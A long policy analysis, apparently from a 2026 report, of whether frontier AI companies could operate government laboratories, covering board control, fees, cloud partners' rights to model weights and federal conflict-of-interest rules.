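Outside investors in Anthropic couldn't vote down a laboratory contract. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders.

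The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Operating contracts tend to last for decades, so the people who signed one for Anthropic would probably not be the ones who had to keep it going.

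OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares after the 2025 reorganisation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to oppose that reorganisation. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model.

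Under that condition, OpenAI's directors might have to ignore the cost to shareholders when deciding whether to run a government laboratory that tested models for dangerous abilities. The ordinary three-way balance would apply to a laboratory that did chemistry or served models to federal offices. Nobody has tested how broadly the condition applies, and the attorneys general were presumably thinking of OpenAI's own models. The foundation also has a financial interest, because the value of its OpenAI shares determines how much it can give away.

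A board with the legal power to put the mission first may not be able to use it. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on this problem by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. The paper's title refers to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, over the brand's social mission. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion did not solve the underlying problem of giving such boards power over investors. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days, without any court getting involved. A board that sent hundreds of unwilling researchers to do low-paid government work could meet the same resistance, which seems a bigger danger than a lawsuit.

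Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders and no charter mission that could bind Alphabet. Alphabet's managers would decide whether to take a laboratory contract, or its board would if the contract were large. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes, so other investors couldn't block them. The directors would have to justify the contract by its long-term value to Alphabet, which wouldn't be difficult because the company faces antitrust cases and sells cloud services to federal agencies.

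### What investors have been promised

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and unvested shares. That was about 22 times its annualized revenue, based on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. The price makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company effectively put the size of its market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025.

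The Tech Portal reports that the company has also promised its suppliers about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could afford to run a laboratory. But its spending plans depend on customers using nearly everything it buys.

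Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of those customers pay according to how much they use the models, and that Anthropic expects this to continue. If Anthropic had no spare computing capacity, taking some away from customers would therefore cut its income. Taking away researchers would slow the development of future models. In thezvi's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A government laboratory would most want the people who do that work.

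Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that profit was not the company's only aim, which would help directors defend a low-paid contract. It uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical column which points out that Anthropic doesn't guarantee it will achieve that purpose. The column also complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because profit was not the only aim, but the shares rose more than 34% on their first day.

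On the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's AI safe and said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An operator has to accept a good deal of government direction, so if Amodei later signed an operating contract, he would have to explain how it was consistent with that statement.

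OpenAI's last reported valuation before its own planned listing was $852 billion, in a March funding round. Once it lists, it will have to make the same kind of promises to a much larger group of investors.

### The fee on a $5 billion laboratory

The operator of a laboratory that costs $5 billion a year to run would earn $25 million to $50 million a year at a fee of 0.5% to 1%, which is a reasonable range for a large research laboratory. Martin Marietta's first fee at Sandia was under 1% of the budget, and universities that run science laboratories generally accept fees near the bottom of the range. Fees at the weapons laboratories have sometimes been higher. In 2014 the company that ran Los Alamos could have earned about $63 million, or roughly 3% of the budget, but the Department of Energy paid it only about $6 million after a waste drum from the laboratory burst underground. At 3%, the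 operator of the $5 billion laboratory could earn $150 million.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $184 million a day, so even the 3% fee would be less than one day's revenue. A $50 million fee would equal about six and a half hours of Anthropic's revenue, or little more than an hour of Alphabet's, which was more than $400 billion in 2025.

Computing costs much more. Suppose Anthropic moved a tenth of its computing to the laboratory and its sales fell by a tenth as a result. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company 55% of its revenue in the first half of the year. At that ratio, the government would reimburse Anthropic about $3.7 billion a year for computing, which would fit within the laboratory's budget.

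| Amount per year, at Anthropic's third-quarter rate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $68 billion |
| Revenue lost with a tenth of the computing | $6.8 billion |
| Cost of that computing, which the government would reimburse | $3.7 billion |
| Loss left over before any fee | $3.1 billion |
| Fee at 0.5% to 1% | $25 million to $50 million |

The remaining loss would be 60 to 120 times the fee, and the company would still have to pay for its other staff, offices and research from lower revenue. Anthropic already had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

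The government couldn't make up the difference by paying a bigger fee, because federal law limits the fixed fee on a cost-plus-fixed-fee research contract to 15% of the estimated cost. The maximum fee on this laboratory would be $750 million, about a quarter of the loss.

Several of these assumptions probably overstate the cost. Anthropic might have spare computing, or it might take the tenth from research. Sales would then not fall at first, and the damage would come later through weaker models. If the government bought the laboratory's chips, the company would give up hardly any computing.

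It would still have to give up people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and took in over $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the previous 12 months, according to the prospectus figures that thezvi quotes. At that average, 200 researchers would account for $1.3 billion of revenue. Nobody can say how much sales would fall if they left, and the drop might be very small for a year. But if the loss were only a tenth of that $1.3 billion, or about $130 million, it would be more than twice the $50 million fee.

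The share price matters even more to investors. A 1% fall from the offer price would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $15 billion on paper, as much as a $50 million annual fee would bring in 300 years. The directors would care much more about how investors reacted to the contract than about its fee. A company might do better to refuse the fee, as AT&T did, and accept the goodwill instead.

### Whether a public mission makes it easier

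Public benefit status arguably makes it easier for a company to run a government laboratory. A public benefit corporation's directors can say openly that they are accepting less money to do something useful, while Alphabet's have to find a business reason. Anthropic's founders chose the form partly for this protection. The company's mission is also worded broadly enough to cover most public work. Its 2021 charter referred to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Delaware company records found by Willison (2026). The purpose is now the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A laboratory that tested dangerous models or worked on disease would fit either version.

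The same words would also support a refusal. Directors could reasonably decide that a weapons laboratory would help the United States at the expense of the rest of humanity. They could also decide that their researchers would do more good working on the safety of the company's own models, which more people use. The law lets directors put the public ahead of profit and decide for themselves what the public needs. A court would defer to a refusal as readily as to an agreement to run the laboratory, and the public couldn't sue.

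Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it sometimes makes sacrifices for its mission. The Indian Express reports that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Earlier in the year, it gave up military business to keep its two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, which took it further away from government work. But thezvi, who generally thinks well of the company, found that the prospectus played down how much it would give up for safety.

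A company could amend its charter to name public laboratory work as one of its specific benefits. This would give directors a better reason to accept a contract, but they would still have to balance it against other interests, and only shareholders could sue them over the result. An agency that wanted a firmer commitment would have to put it in the operating contract, with a long notice period and payments if the company left early.

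### Government shares in the companies

In 2026 politicians and executives also proposed connecting the companies with the public through partial government ownership. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its equity, worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and the other companies had not said they would join.

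Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). President Trump said in June that his team would "look into" giving the public a share of AI companies.

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 41 companies in which the administration has already taken stakes, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest stake, in the chip maker Intel, was bought for $8.9 billion in August 2025 and was recently worth about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Analysts told Mint that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

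A 5% public stake would do little to ease the directors' problem, because they would owe the same duties to the holders of the other 95%, and the public would bear only about $150 million of the $3.1 billion annual loss in the example. An Alaska-style dividend might make the problem worse, because it would give every citizen a small reason to want the company to earn more from its commercial business.

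If the government owned 50% of a company, it would control the company or come close to it, while also being the customer that wanted cheap work. Delaware courts most closely examine deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, unless independent directors or the other shareholders have approved them. A no-fee laboratory contract that would be easy to defend today could therefore become much harder to defend.

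Owning shares would also weaken the government as a customer. If it owned 5% of OpenAI, a 1% fall in the company's value would cost the government more than $400 million, over eight times the $50 million fee. Officials who ought to withhold the fee after a bad year, or give the contract to a rival, would know that doing so in public might hurt the government's own investment. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute made a similar point to CBS News, comparing the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Trump said in November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about charges of insider trading. As a laboratory's sponsor, the government would learn a great deal about the operator's technology and finances, so it would have the same worry whenever it wanted to buy or sell shares.

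Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, calls the government's holdings in the AI supply chain a possible "point of leverage for a future president", a phrase that Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes with disapproval. A president could presumably use shares in an AI company to press it to accept a laboratory contract. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, thinks foreign customers would stop trusting a company partly owned by the American government. If he is right, a government stake would also hurt the other shareholders by reducing sales abroad, and make them less willing to give anything up for public work.

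The least harmful proposal is for the government to be a passive shareholder. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes putting the shares in a separate public fund with limited or no votes, keeping them away from any ministry that buys or regulates AI, and leaving public contracts open to competition. This would resolve much of the conflict between the government's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator. It would also remove the government's leverage as a shareholder, so an agency that wanted the company to run a laboratory would have to negotiate the contract like any other customer.

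## Rights that cloud partners hold over the companies' models

An agency that wanted a frontier company to run a laboratory would also have to consider the company's cloud partners. Microsoft, Amazon and Google provide OpenAI and Anthropic with money and computing power, and in return they hold rights, including some over the models. How much these rights restrict a deal depends on what the government asks for. OpenAI can probably license a model to the government today, but it can't give the government exclusive rights to that model before 2033, because Microsoft also has a licence.

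### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which Fortune (2025) describes as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. The two companies then signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to confirm any claim to have reached AGI. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models made after AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

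Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were due to end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models, and it included models intended only for internal use or research. It excluded model weights, model designs, and the code for running models and fine-tuning them (training a finished model further on new material), all of which a public laboratory would also need. Microsoft kept its rights to these, presumably until 2032.

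The October agreement also required OpenAI to run its API on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI. Customers' software uses the API to send requests to a model. National security customers of the US government were exempt and could have API access on any cloud. That would have helped an agency that wanted to use a model, but API access doesn't include a copy of the weights. OpenAI also gained permission to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. If it needed permission for that, it may also have needed Microsoft's consent to give weights to a laboratory.

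When OpenAI later announced new funding and partners, the companies said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that the October terms still applied. Those terms changed on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although they will reach Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, which the amendment officially permitted.

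The end of exclusivity matters most for a laboratory, because an exclusive licence can prevent even the owner from licensing anyone else. OpenAI probably no longer needs Microsoft's consent to license a model to the government. But the companies didn't say in April whether the research rights or the expert panel were still in effect.

OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The April announcement doesn't give the percentage or the cap, and it is unclear whether a laboratory's reimbursed costs would count as revenue. If they did, a 1% share at a laboratory costing $5 billion a year would be $50 million, as much as OpenAI would earn from a 1% fee for running it.

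### Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic's models

*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the best public description of Amazon's rights. According to the review, Amazon has a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services, and Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of its models on Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to AI models. Amazon told the regulator that its engineers would use the models through Bedrock, which sounds more like a right of access than a right to take the weights and change them. But the regulator blacked out some of the terms.

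Amazon could also advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. A contract to run a laboratory wouldn't change who controls Anthropic, but a merger into a national project might. Amazon could then bid against the government if this right survived Anthropic's stock market listing.

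Less is public about Google's rights. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, mainly because their agreements on computing and distribution were not exclusive. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, summarised the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships together. They found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies intellectual property and performance data "to varying degrees", and that both sides could share engineers and training data, though not every term applied to every partnership. They warned that a cloud company could use what it learned to build competing models.

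Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, goes through the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October for its listing. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google but, judging by his list, no licence to Claude. The public therefore can't tell how long either company's rights to Claude last or whether they cover the weights.

| Partner and AI company | Known rights in the models | When they end | Not public |
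|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Licence to models and products, non-exclusive since April 2026 | After 2032 | Whether it covers subsidiaries or a model made for one customer; current research rights |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Non-exclusive licence for use in Amazon's services; future models on Bedrock | Not public | Whether Amazon may take or change the weights |
| Google and Anthropic | Sells Claude through its cloud, on non-exclusive terms | Not public | Most of the licence |
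| Google and Google DeepMind | Both belong to Alphabet | No end date | Internal arrangements |

### Influence through money

Amazon and Google couldn't vote against a laboratory contract, because their Anthropic shares carry no votes. They have more influence as suppliers. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can't cancel unless Amazon seriously breaks the contract. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports minimums of $121.3 billion for Google and $47.2 billion for Microsoft in the updated prospectus of 10 November. The three minimums total about $278 billion.

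Training a model on the government's chips wouldn't reduce these bills, so Anthropic would have a good reason to suggest that the laboratory rent space from Amazon or Google instead, particularly if the rent counted towards its minimum. That could suit a government that wanted to start quickly, but it would also make the cloud partner the laboratory's landlord.

Some of the partners' funding also depends on how Anthropic's business does. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out of the published agreement. If Anthropic moved staff and computing to a public laboratory and its sales fell, it might miss a target and lose funding too.

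Anthropic also needs the cloud companies to reach its customers. They brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". A partner that disliked the laboratory contract could promote its own models more without using any legal right.

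### Google DeepMind has no partner to ask

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the combined team builds Google's Gemini models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns both the models and the cloud service, and Google designs many of its own AI chips. Google could license Gemini's weights to the government without asking another cloud company, which makes it legally the simplest of the three companies to deal with.

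If Google operated a laboratory in its own data center, the government could become dependent on one corporation for nearly everything. Alphabet would own the operator, the data center and the original model, and it would supply the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have contracts with several cloud providers, so an agency could more easily move their models to a site that the operator didn't control.

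### What the government gets under a laboratory contract

Laboratory contracts generally give the government broad rights to work it has paid for, while the operator keeps what it developed with its own money. The Energy Department's standard data clause for its laboratories gives the government unlimited rights in data that the operator first produces under the contract, so the government can copy the data or pass them to another company. "Data" in these contracts covers almost any recorded information, including software. Once the operator has delivered what the contract requires, it can normally use the same data in its own business, subject to security rules.

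The government has rights in an invention if the operator's staff conceived it or first made it work under the contract. If an AI company thought of a training method in its own offices but first got it to work on the laboratory's chips, the method would count as a government-funded invention. The Energy Department can waive its claim to a large company's inventions, and it has a standard waiver for laboratory operators that are for-profit companies. But the data rules probably matter more, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

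The contract treats software that the operator brings differently. The government can run it on the laboratory's computers, back it up, modify it and combine it with other programs, but can't freely give it to outsiders. The same restrictions apply to any modified or combined version that contains the operator's software. The operator has to label the software as restricted. The government can treat an unlabeled file as unrestricted, although the operator can ask to correct the mistake.

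These rules don't clearly cover model weights. They define software as instructions that make a computer do something, and they treat databases as technical data, with different restrictions. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so a lawyer could argue for either label. Copyright is uncertain too, because a training program sets the numbers and American copyright protects works by human authors. A contract for an AI laboratory should therefore specify what each side may do with the weights.

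### An operator fine-tunes its commercial model

Suppose OpenAI runs a public laboratory, brings in a model it trained at its own expense, and fine-tunes it there on classified reports. The laboratory provides the chips and reimburses the staff's pay. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing numerical weights, often all of them, so the training OpenAI funded and the fine-tuning the laboratory funded end up mixed in one file.

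The standard clause would give the government unlimited rights in the changes, because it would have paid for them. It would have much less freedom with the complete model, because the restrictions on OpenAI's original would carry over. The government could run the new model, copy it for backup and train it further at the laboratory. It would probably need OpenAI's permission to give the model to Google or Anthropic to continue the work.

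OpenAI couldn't take a copy of the model trained on classified data out of the laboratory either. People can sometimes get a model to reproduce parts of its training material, so officials would have to treat the whole model file as classified. OpenAI would still have its original model, but not the improvements from the classified training.

Microsoft's rights depend on who owns the modified model. If the contract gives the government title to the changes, OpenAI can't license them to Microsoft, whose licence would still cover only the original model. If OpenAI keeps title to the complete model, Microsoft could argue that its licence covers that model through 2032, like other OpenAI models. OpenAI might answer that a model used only inside a laboratory counts as an internal research model, for which Microsoft's rights end sooner. It isn't clear from the public summaries which argument is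 right.

Secrecy law would stop OpenAI from delivering a classified model to Microsoft in any case, but Microsoft could still claim that OpenAI had broken their agreement. This would give OpenAI a reason to want the government to own the changes.

Unclassified work could reach Microsoft more easily. If OpenAI's staff wrote better fine-tuning code at the laboratory, the standard clause would normally let OpenAI use it commercially. Microsoft kept rights to fine-tuning code in its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Public money could therefore help a company that had no part in the laboratory. The Energy Department might not object, since it often wants its laboratories' inventions to reach industry, but it should know about this before it signs.

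If Anthropic ran a laboratory, the same questions would arise about Amazon's licence and the promise to put future models on Bedrock. Judging by Claude Gov, Anthropic can make a special version for government customers without offering it to everyone, but this is a guess because its licence with Amazon isn't public.

Ownership could be clearer if the operator used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate, much smaller file. For a block of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers, the method represents the changes as the product of two tables, one of 10,000 by 16 and the other of 16 by 10,000. Together, the tables contain 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the block.

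The government could own the small file outright and license the original model, which the file needs in order to work. The method works better for teaching a model a particular task than a large new body of knowledge, so a laboratory with decades of test data might need full fine-tuning.

### Ways round the partners' rights

The simplest way for a company to deal with a cloud partner's rights is to ask the partner for consent. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, it said it would work with Microsoft to deploy the model. Microsoft sells a great deal to the government and would have good reason to agree again, but it might ask for something in return, such as hosting the laboratory. If its consent covered only one model, the laboratory would have to ask again for the next.

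A permanent exception in the partner's agreement would be better. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI offers precedents, since it made an exception for national security customers and left OpenAI's consumer hardware out of Microsoft's rights. These exceptions were part of a much larger deal, in which OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI gave up for each one. An exception for a laboratory would have to cover the subsidiary that held the operating contract, the models it trained and the methods its staff brought with them.

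The operator could also train a new model from scratch, through a separate subsidiary and on government chips. The government would then have a strong claim to the weights, as long as the training used none of the company's existing models or data. This is by far the most expensive option. For a frontier model, the government would need something like the $53 billion site described earlier, and it would be paying to recreate a capability the company already had. The cloud partner might still claim rights to the model, because licences often cover a company's subsidiaries and the staff would probably use the parent's methods. Training from scratch is much more realistic for a laboratory that needs only smaller, specialised models.

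The government could settle for a licence to the existing weights. This would cost far less than a new model, and since April OpenAI can probably grant one without asking Microsoft. The licence should allow the government to run the model at any of its sites, train it further and pass it to a new operator. OpenAI would presumably resist the transfer right most, because the new operator could be a competitor. Like a licence to the training code, this one would need to cover later versions.

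Compulsion would be the hardest option to carry out. The Cairo Review predicts that officials will turn to emergency powers, procurement pressure or export controls if cloud contracts block their access. Federal law lets the government and its contractors use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, and the owner can only sue for payment. But that law doesn't cover trade secrets, and secrecy is the main protection for model weights. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government might have to pay for taking them.

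An order under the Defense Production Act would protect the company from damages if obeying it meant breaking a promise to a partner. But it wouldn't cancel the partner's licence, so Microsoft would keep its rights to the original model. If the government tried to cancel those rights, it might owe both companies compensation.

The government could easily remove much of this uncertainty. The agency could refuse to award an operating contract until its lawyers had read, in confidence, the company's agreements with its cloud partners. If the lawyers found that an exception was needed, the agency could make the company obtain one before any of the company's staff or models entered the laboratory.

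## Conflicts of interest when the operator also sells AI

A company running a government-owned laboratory would still sell its own AI. Its staff might advise officials on which models to buy, test a competitor's model, or learn how the competitor trained it. Federal purchasing law treats these situations as organizational conflicts of interest, and the government's contracting officers must address any serious conflict before they award a contract.

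### Three kinds of conflict

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* aims to keep contractors out of roles that might bias their judgment and to stop them from gaining an unfair advantage in competing for federal work. Lawyers usually sort these conflicts of interest into biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information.

Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the regulation to define these three classes. The government published a draft, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), in the Federal Register in January 2025 but has not made it final. The 2025 rewrite of the regulation left the draft out, and the FAR Council plans to issue a policy later, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Fox Rothschild. The council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) announced replacement text for the part that contains the existing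 conflict rules. The permanent version that the council proposed in September 2026 makes no substantive changes to those rules, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The existing rules therefore still matter most, although the rewrite is moving many worked examples from the regulation into a guide.

Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps set the terms of a competition it could then enter. Suppose OpenAI ran a laboratory for the Energy Department, and officials asked the staff to write the requirements for an AI system that all the national laboratories would use. If the staff required a certain score on a coding test, or a particular way for the model to operate other software, they could describe OpenAI's own product, perhaps without meaning to.

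A contractor that writes complete specifications for an existing product normally can't supply it under those specifications, at least until the first production contract ends. But a contractor that helped develop a system may still supply it. An AI company running a laboratory would nearly always have developed something there, so it could often claim this exception. The rule on work statements also covers only material that leads to a work statement "directly, predictably, and without delay." If agencies began using a test to choose models two years after the laboratory published it, the operator could probably still bid.

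Impaired objectivity is a bigger problem for a laboratory that tests models. Suppose Anthropic's staff had to judge, before release, whether Google's Gemini and Anthropic's own Claude could help with cyberattacks. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor may not evaluate its own offers or a competitor's without "proper safeguards to ensure objectivity." That rule covers bids, not safety tests, but the regulation's general principles extend to situations it does not list. In its closest example, a company that helps a regulator process licence applications should not advise any of the applicants during the work or for a reasonable time afterwards. An AI company testing its own models would be in the position of an applicant.

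The operator would have much more money at stake in its AI sales than in its fee for running the laboratory. If a bad result delayed a new Claude model by a week and cost Anthropic a tenth of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $129 million at its third-quarter rate, more than twice the $50 million fee on a $5 billion laboratory.

The bias might also be accidental, and might not favour the operator. Testers have to find the prompts and tools that bring out everything a model can do, and if Anthropic ran the laboratory, its staff would be best at doing this with Claude. Claude could then look more dangerous than Gemini only because the testers got more out of it, and Google could release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had found.

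The same test would give the operator unequal access to information, because Google would have to hand over an unreleased model and perhaps some details of its training. A contractor that sees other companies' secrets while advising the government must sign an agreement with each of them not to disclose the information or use it for any other purpose, and the contracting officer must get copies. In one Federal Acquisition Regulation example, a company that studies lasers for an agency may not use what it learns from other firms to supply lasers to the government.

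These agreements would cover commercial use too, so Anthropic would break its promise if it used one of Google's training methods for Claude. This would be difficult to prove, because companies often arrive at similar methods independently. The 2025 draft wouldn't help Google much. It defines unequal access in terms of government-provided information that could help a company win a government contract, whereas Google would lose mainly in the commercial market.

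An operator would also know the government's secret test questions. If the questions got into the company's training data, its models would score well on the tests without being any better at the work. Agencies that used the scores to choose a supplier would then favour the operator.

The draft would exempt purchases of commercial products, which would probably include a licence to a finished model. It would not exempt services that the government buys directly, and a subscription to a model that runs on the company's own servers looks more like a service. The same company could therefore face different conflict rules depending on how it delivered the same model.

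### What a research center owes its sponsor

If the laboratory were a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the operator would also owe its sponsor objectivity, independence and full disclosure. Officials can accept an ordinary contractor's conflict of interest if they reduce it enough, but an FFRDC must be free of conflicts.

The disclosure duty is too narrow for an AI company. It covers the center's affairs, but the sponsor would most need to know about the parent company's, such as which models it was about to release and whether it had moved researchers off the laboratory's work. The sponsoring agreement could require this information. It could also require the company to report conflicts that arise after the award, because an AI company could easily launch a product halfway through a five-year contract that competes with the laboratory's work. The January 2025 draft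 proposed such a requirement for contractors.

A center may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms or bid for other federal contracts, but the ban on bidding does not have to cover its parent company's work outside the center. This makes sense for Honeywell, which sells aircraft parts and building controls, because little of Sandia's work would help it win those orders. In an AI company, the center and the product teams would probably use much of the same code and many of the same methods, so it would be hard to say which work was outside the center.

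However, the exemption covers only bidding. It doesn't allow the parent to use the center's privileged information, and the center must still be free of conflicts of interest. The sponsor may also choose to apply the ban to the parent.

Anthropic could afford a complete ban on federal sales, but it probably wouldn't accept one for this contract. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $100 million a year, which is about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate but twice the fee it could expect from the laboratory. A complete ban would probably hurt the government more than the company, because so few firms make models of this quality. It would be more sensible to bar the parent company only from federal sales where the laboratory had written the requirements or tested the competing models.

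### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department's own standard conflict clause also applies to the contractor's affiliates, so Anthropic could not avoid it by holding the laboratory contract through a subsidiary. For a set number of years, the contractor and its affiliates may not take part in department contracts that stem directly from their work under the laboratory contract. They also may not use the department's unpublished information for private purposes without permission. If the contractor breaks these terms, the department can end the contract for default and exclude it from related work.

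For contracts to run a laboratory, the department's purchasing rules require the contracting officer to include suitable limits on dealings between the laboratory's staff and the parent company. These limits cover who from the parent can enter the site, what technical information can leave it, and any other advantages the parent might get from running it. This comes closer than the general regulation to addressing the problem of a shared AI business. But the officer decides which limits are suitable, and the wording may change because agencies are revising their own purchasing rules alongside the general regulation.

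The standard clause also lets the company sell the government its standard commercial items, which could include its main AI model. The clause does not cover every way an operator can put its own interests first. Lockheed Martin's lobbying to keep the Sandia contract, for example, had nothing to do with biased advice.

### Which remedies would still work

When two businesses share staff, code and chips, remedies that depend on keeping them apart work poorly, and limits on what the company may do work better.

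**Avoidance** means designing the work so that the conflict never arises. The contract could say that the laboratory will not test competitors' models or write requirements for federal purchases. The 2025 draft also suggests asking several contractors for advice instead of one, and avoiding tasks that require subjective judgment. Avoidance would work even if the laboratory and the company shared everything, because there would be no advice to bias. But the government would have to find someone else to do the testing, which may be the work it needs most.

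**Firewalls** limit who can see what. The 2025 draft treats them as a way to reduce unequal access to information, and they can work well for files. The laboratory could keep a competitor's model on a separate network and log everyone who used it. But a firewall doesn't reduce impaired objectivity, because employees behind it still know which company they work for, and many own its shares. A researcher with $5 million of shares gains $50,000 when the price rises by 1%.

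Shared code makes a firewall between the company and the laboratory much weaker. If engineers at both places work on the same software, every update could carry something from the laboratory into the company's product. The government could let updates move freely from the company to the laboratory but review any going the other way. That would protect the laboratory's secrets, but the company's engineers would soon have to maintain two versions of the software.

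Files are easier to control than what researchers remember. A researcher who has learned that a competitor's method works will still know it after returning to the parent company, and that knowledge can save months of failed experiments. A waiting period before returning to commercial work would help more in AI than in most industries, because the information goes out of date quickly. Paying 20 departing researchers $1 million each to stay away from commercial work for a year would cost $20 million, or 0.4% of a $5 billion budget. Federal limits on the pay that contractors can charge to the government might be an obstacle.

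**A ring-fenced subsidiary** combines several of these barriers. Sandia Corporation shows that a subsidiary can have its own staff, pensions and board. An AI version would also need its own copy of the code, its own chips and staff without shares in the parent. Compensating staff for the missing shares would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that senior AI researchers in industry earn at least five times the pay limit for most government workers. The subsidiary could give fairly independent advice, but it would lose much of the daily contact with the parent's researchers that made the company attractive as an operator.

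Independent reviewers could check the operator's tests well, because a second team can rerun them. The Federation estimates that testing needs millions of dollars of computing a year, while training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions, so reviewers could check the results for far less than it cost to make the models. They would find it harder to notice that the operator had never run a test that might embarrass it, so they should also help choose the tests.

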